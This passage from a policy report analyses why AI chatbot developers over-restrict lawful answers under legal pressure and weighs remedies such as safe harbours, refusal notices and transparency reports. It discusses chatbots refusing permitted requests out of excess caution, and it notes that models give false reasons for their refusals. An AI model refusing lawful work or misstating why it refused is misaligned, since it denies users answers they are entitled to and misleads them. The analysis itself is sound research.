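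The scores changed mostly in the middle of the range, and the number of extremely hateful tweets hardly changed, although the law was aimed at clearly illegal posts. The reduction may have included unpleasant but lawful tweets, which would be a chilling effect, but no lawyer labelled the tweets, so this is uncertain.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared groups within Germany. After the law, tweets about refugees from the users who had previously been most toxic became 19 percent less toxic, relative to those from other users. For AfD followers the reduction was about 5 percent. The larger figure may partly reflect chance, since people selected for unusually toxic tweets in one period tend to post less toxic ones in the next.

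The researchers found no sign that users were withdrawing from controversial political issues, although refugees and terrorism received less attention than before. They also estimated that the law increased the number of people using the affected platforms by 8.1 percent. This increase suggests that users were not leaving to escape censorship, but the platforms could still have deleted lawful posts.

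Neither study can separate deletion by the platform from restraint by users, because both relied on tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them. That difference is essential to the question of over-compliance, because users choose to write milder tweets but have no say when a platform deletes a lawful one.

More direct evidence suggests that the feared mass deletions didn't happen. Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* reports removal rates of 21.2 percent at Facebook and 10.8 percent at Twitter, and concludes that the law didn't make platforms delete posts before checking them. A company that gave in to every complaint would have had a rate near 100 percent. But Facebook preferred to remove posts under its own vague community standards, and the complaint figures provide little information about those removals.

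Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful ones were still online. Hateful tweets in German were no more likely to have disappeared than those in languages without a law comparable to Germany's NetzDG. The threat of a €50 million fine had therefore not led Twitter to remove hateful tweets thoroughly, let alone excessively. The study doesn't show what NetzDG changed, because it defined hate by Twitter's own policy and has no data from before the law.

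Evidence that most deleted comments in Germany, France and Sweden were lawful is consistent with fear of the law, but it doesn't show that a law caused the deletions. The comments also came from a single period in 2023. Overly strict regulation can suppress legal speech, as the Future of Free Speech, which collected the evidence, warned in Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*. But the differences between countries don't do much to show whether it did so here. By rough estimates from the same data, lawful comments were deleted most often in Germany on YouTube, but most often in France on Facebook.

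The design of the fines may explain why NetzDG produced so little visible over-removal. According to Andres and Slivko, lawmakers wanted to avoid excessive deletion, so they tied fines to systematic failures in handling complaints rather than to individual decisions. Until September 2021, the only fine to take legal effect was against Facebook, for a faulty compliance report. A platform that wrongly kept one post therefore faced an expected sanction close to zero.

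### Tests with false takedown notices

Researchers have also tested over-removal by sending companies deliberately invalid complaints. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, posted a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli with ten internet providers and sent them false copyright complaints. The text had long been out of copyright, but seven of the ten took it down. In 2011 Rishabh Dara, working with India's Centre for Internet and Society, sent flawed notices to seven online companies, and six removed more than they had to.

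The researchers controlled both the text and the complaint, so they could be fairly sure the complaint caused the removal. But the samples were tiny, and neither test compared companies facing different penalties.

The results are compatible with those from NetzDG. A host that ignored a notice could become liable for that particular text and lost almost nothing by removing it, whereas under NetzDG one wrong decision to keep a post was unlikely to lead to a fine.

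### How far these results apply to models

A Chinese chatbot developer is more like the hosts in the takedown tests than like Twitter under NetzDG. It earns very little from one political answer, and officials can delay a launch over answers they dislike. So the German findings don't show that Chinese developers restrict only what they must, though they are evidence against the broader claim that any law with large fines leads companies to suppress much lawful speech.

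The effect sizes in the German studies of platforms don't transfer to AI developers. A developer that sets limits in advance has less information than a platform that can read a post before deciding whether to delete it, so the developer may restrict more. Researchers also can't simply repeat the German studies on chatbots, because chatbot refusals leave no public record.

Several of the names that ChatGPT refused to write belonged to people who had objected to its answers about them. Researchers could test whether complaints cause such refusals by recruiting volunteers with a modest public profile and randomly choosing half of them to complain to a developer about true statements its chatbot makes about them. The researchers would ask the chatbot about all the volunteers every week. If it stopped answering questions about those who had complained but not about the others, the complaints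 would be the cause, whatever reasons the company gave. Randomly choosing which complaints threaten a lawsuit would show how much the legal threat adds.

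## Measures that could narrow the gap

Lawmakers and developers could reduce over-compliance in several ways, but some people think that they should leave most of it alone.

### Whether caution is a cost

A developer loses very little by refusing a lawful request, even though the user goes without an answer. Users often can't see what a model has withheld, so they don't complain or switch to another model, and competition does little to correct the excess caution.

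The loss can also affect many people. Calvet-Bademunt, in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, cites a survey in which about one in five US voters had asked chatbots about elections and politics. The Oversight Board points out that a restriction in an underlying model can affect every product other companies build on it, and that those companies may find the restriction hard to override. Caution may even cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Miers and Yeh argue that developers facing liability will invest less in detecting suicidal users, because any such work creates legal risk when a user later comes to harm.

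The case for caution is that answering a dangerous request can do far more harm than refusing a safe one. Someone who gets a refusal can usually look elsewhere, but a voter who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer can't vote, and suicide is irreversible. A developer that can't pick out the one dangerous request in a hundred may reasonably decline them all.

Defenders of caution can also argue that a company may choose what its product says, just as a newspaper may decline an opinion piece without giving a legal reason. *LLM Civic Discourse Convening* describes developers' different aims, with Anthropic seeking political even-handedness and OpenAI seeking objectivity. The public also seems sympathetic to restrictions. A survey by The Future of Free Speech, described in a FIRE article, found that people around the world support strict guardrails on AI content, whether companies or governments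 impose them.

The argument about harm is stronger for some topics than for others. In the earlier example, each answer was worth 1 to the developer and 5 to the user, and one answer in 100 broke the law. Refusing the whole topic is better overall only if that one violation does more than 600 worth of harm. An illegal answer about drug doses might do that much harm, but illegal satire about a king almost certainly wouldn't.

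The argument about choice doesn't depend on harm, but it covers only what a company wants to withhold. A developer that would answer if it weren't afraid of a fine isn't exercising editorial judgement. Most of the proposed measures would give that developer more freedom, and only a duty to answer would reduce it.

### Narrower definitions and official examples

A clearer rule changes p, the chance that a court or regulator would judge an answer unlawful. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* recommends that governments limit output rules to illegal content, define that content clearly and let independent courts decide who is responsible for it. The initiative's members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups. New York's chatbot bill moved in this direction when its sponsor replaced a ban on "substantive" professional advice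 with a ban on impersonating a professional.

Regulators could also publish examples of requests that a model may lawfully answer. Suppose such a list covers 70 of the 100 requests in the earlier example. The one unlawful request must then be among the other 30, so the chance that any of those breaks the law rises from 1 percent to 3.3 percent. With a sanction of 200, the result depends on how often regulators act:

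| Chance of enforcement | Lawful requests refused without the list | Lawful requests refused with the list |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 29 |
| 20% | 0 | 29 |

When enforcement is certain, the list of official examples leads the developer to answer 70 lawful requests it would otherwise refuse. When enforcement is weak, the developer would answer every request if there were no list. With the list, requests that aren't on it look risky enough to refuse, so the developer refuses the unlawful request but also 29 lawful ones. Official examples can therefore increase over-compliance if developers treat anything not on the list as suspect.

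Clear legal wording also helps little if officials enforce the law selectively, a risk that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues see in India. And it does not change a company's own vague policies.

There is hardly any evidence on whether clearer rules change refusals. New York's bill didn't pass, so no one could measure the effect of its narrower wording. Gemini kept avoiding politics after India withdrew the vaguest parts of its AI advisory, but that is a poor test because Google's election limits predated the advisory. No clearer law explains the large fall in refusals between 2024 and 2025.

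### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has taken certain precautions. It reduces D, the sanction, to zero for companies that qualify.

The difficulty is knowing in advance who qualifies. If s is the chance that a court accepts the developer's precautions, the developer answers when

b > p × e × (1 − s) × D.

With b at 1, p at 1 percent, certain enforcement and a sanction of 200, the developer answers only if s, the chance that the safe harbour protects it, is above 50 percent. A safe harbour for "reasonable precautions" may not meet that threshold when nobody knows what a court will call reasonable. A checklist is more predictable, but a company can complete every item on it and still sell a dangerous product.

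Laws that protect developers who take certain precautions would also work better if those precautions didn't require withholding answers. Internet hosts that received false copyright complaints could avoid liability by removing the text, and most did. A chatbot law that protected any company whose model referred distressed users to a crisis line would similarly reward developers for showing the number to everyone. A warning, by contrast, doesn't stop anyone from getting an answer, and the Georgia court that ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case gave the company some credit for warning users about mistakes.

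Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider shields like Section 230 for chatbots that offer mental health support. Section 230 doesn't require websites to take precautions in exchange for immunity, so a close copy would remove most of developers' fear of liability and, with it, much of the pressure to prevent harm. This objection is serious if Frances is right that only lawsuits can control AI companies. Miers and Yeh also mention a Pennsylvania lawmaker's proposal to fund models that identify suicide risk among veterans. Such research doesn't change liability, and it helps developers distinguish dangerous conversations from harmless ones, which would reduce both missed dangers and needless restrictions.

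### Sanctions that fit the harm

Making sanctions proportionate to harm also changes D, but it helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example, the sanction of 200 already equals the harm from one violation, yet the developer refuses the whole topic because most of the benefit of answering goes to users. It would start answering only if the sanction fell below 100, half the harm.

Making penalties proportional to harm helps most where the penalty is far larger than the harm, as when a regulator can close a service over one answer. Setting penalties below the actual harm would lead developers to allow more lawful answers, but it would also give those that could cheaply separate lawful requests from unlawful ones less reason to do so. Legislators may also find it hard to defend charging companies less than the damage they cause.

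Another option is to punish poor systems rather than single mistakes, as Germany did with NetzDG. This mainly lowers e, the chance of enforcement, for any one answer. The European Union is about to apply a law of this general type to a chatbot under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), OpenAI has four months to comply with additional duties, including assessing and reducing "systemic risks". The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that the company must also remove illegal content or risk fines.

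A duty to manage risk overall could reduce or increase refusals. It makes a single bad answer less dangerous to OpenAI, but "systemic risk" is vague, and refusing more is an easy way for a company to show that it takes such risk seriously. Researchers could compare ChatGPT's refusals before and after the deadline with those of chatbots the Commission hasn't designated.

### A duty to answer lawful requests

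The measures so far make answering safer. A limit on refusals makes refusing more expensive. If r is the expected penalty for refusing one lawful request, the developer answers when

b + r > p × e × D.

In the example, any r above 1 is enough. China's 5 percent cap is such a limit, and its main weakness is that developers choose the questions. Even with better questions, a developer could avoid the penalty by giving bland answers, because a refusal is much easier to count than a missing fact.

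Any such duty also requires someone to decide which answers a company owes its users. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement on "suppression of accuracy in AI systems". Calvet-Bademunt's organisation, The Future of Free Speech, told the commission in July 2026 that the statement would violate the First Amendment. The think tank has spent years criticising chatbots for refusing too much, so its objection shows that people can want companies to answer more without wanting officials to make them. Calvert notes that all but one of the commission's examples of distorted answers are hypothetical, which is weak support for a federal policy.

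A company can set a limit for itself without raising that problem. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Users can publicly hold OpenAI to this promise, but the company can change it.

### Keeping a restriction in its own country

If a developer applies a restriction only in the country that requires it, p, e and D stay the same there. The developer recovers b everywhere else, where that country's law posed little danger. The potential gain is large because, as Calvet-Bademunt observes, many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide.

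OpenAI has started to separate the local parts of its service from the global model. It is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Although this version is meant for teaching, a company that can add one country's curriculum can probably also add one country's content restrictions without imposing them on users elsewhere.

This works only for restrictions on outputs. A government that controls a model's training data affects every user of that model, and the company may be unable to repair the damage by retraining. The Global Network Initiative therefore prefers narrow limits on outputs to conditions on inputs.

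Local blocking can also weaken a company's reason to resist government demands. A company has a strong commercial reason to fight a restriction that would spoil its product worldwide, but it may give in if switching off a few answers in one country would satisfy the government. Officials may then ask for more, which would leave users there worse off even as users elsewhere gained. The Global Network Initiative asks companies to check first whether a demand is lawful, legitimate, necessary and proportionate, and to push back or limit their compliance if it isn't.

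### Telling users when the law caused a refusal

A notice changes b but not the legal risk. A user who knows that something is missing can look elsewhere or complain, so the developer has more to lose by withholding it.

In July 2026 the Oversight Board recommended notices that cover company policies and government pressure as well as legal restrictions. It said each notice should name the country and the restriction involved. In 2024, following earlier advice from the Board, Meta began telling people whether their posts were removed because of a government request.

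OpenAI had already promised something similar in February, when it said that each ChatGPT response would indicate any content omitted "due to legal requirements", with the type of information removed and the reason. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, also commits the company to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws. It encourages businesses that build on OpenAI's models to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to, so someone using a bank's or school's assistant may never see a notice.

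OpenAI's wording also leaves out most over-compliance, because no legal requirement causes the omission when a developer withholds a lawful answer to be safe. An accurate notice would have to give the company's caution as the reason, which the Board's broader list of causes would cover.

A company might also cite the law to justify a restriction that is its own preference. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* criticised the first version of OpenAI's rules, from 2024, for treating a refusal to give shoplifting tips as a matter of obeying the law, although such general tips are usually legal in the United States. The essay objected only to the reason given for the refusal.

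Developers also cannot rely on the model to write the notice, because models give false reasons for their refusals. A filter or a country-specific instruction can trigger a reliable notice because the service can record which rule it applied. There may be no such record for a refusal learned in training. Moving legal restrictions out of the model and into local filters would therefore make it easier for developers to tell users about them.

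### Publishing government demands

Publishing officials' demands gives developers better estimates of p and e, which they otherwise guess from rumours and a few dramatic cases. It may also lower e if officials become reluctant to make demands they would have to defend in public.

AI developers could follow the model of Google's reports on content removal. Every six months, Google counts the requests it receives from courts and government agencies, including requests to review whether content breaks Google's own rules. Counting requests for these reviews is important because officials can use a company's rules to get lawful content removed.

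OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, 146 of them for content, but gives no count of demands to change what its models say. The figures on user data are still relevant to the chilling effect. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) explains that police can ask an AI company to identify whoever entered a particular prompt, and people who know this may decide not to ask their questions.

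OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company received no orders from EU member states that year to act against illegal content or hand over information. This covers only legally binding orders under the Digital Services Act, so it would not include informal requests, such as a phone call from an official. A low count can reflect either a relaxed government or a very cautious company, because a developer that blocks everything officials might dislike will also receive few orders.

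Brazil's 2026 election rules could produce more informative numbers. In response to the rules, OpenAI has published a compliance plan and directs Brazilian authorities to a portal where they can ask it to remove or restrict content. Counting those requests and reporting how many the company granted would be simple.

The Oversight Board wants companies to go further and explain how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training to the finished product. It also recommended that they:

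- publish a policy on demands that conflict with international human rights law
- look for restrictive laws that their models have absorbed by accident, and correct the effects
- explain their approach to safety and to reducing risk to business and government customers, in standard documents such as system cards, which describe a model's testing and limits.

Suzor adds that independent experts should keep assessing the models.

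The Next Web notes that the recommendations aren't binding. Even Meta, which has to carry out the Board's decisions about individual posts, only has to respond to its policy recommendations. None of the six developers in the study is known to have adopted the new recommendations. OpenAI's promise to label legal omissions comes closest, but OpenAI made it five months before the Board's report. According to Abdalla, the Global Network Initiative's members were still discussing in November 2026 how companies should respond to government demands to restrict AI content.
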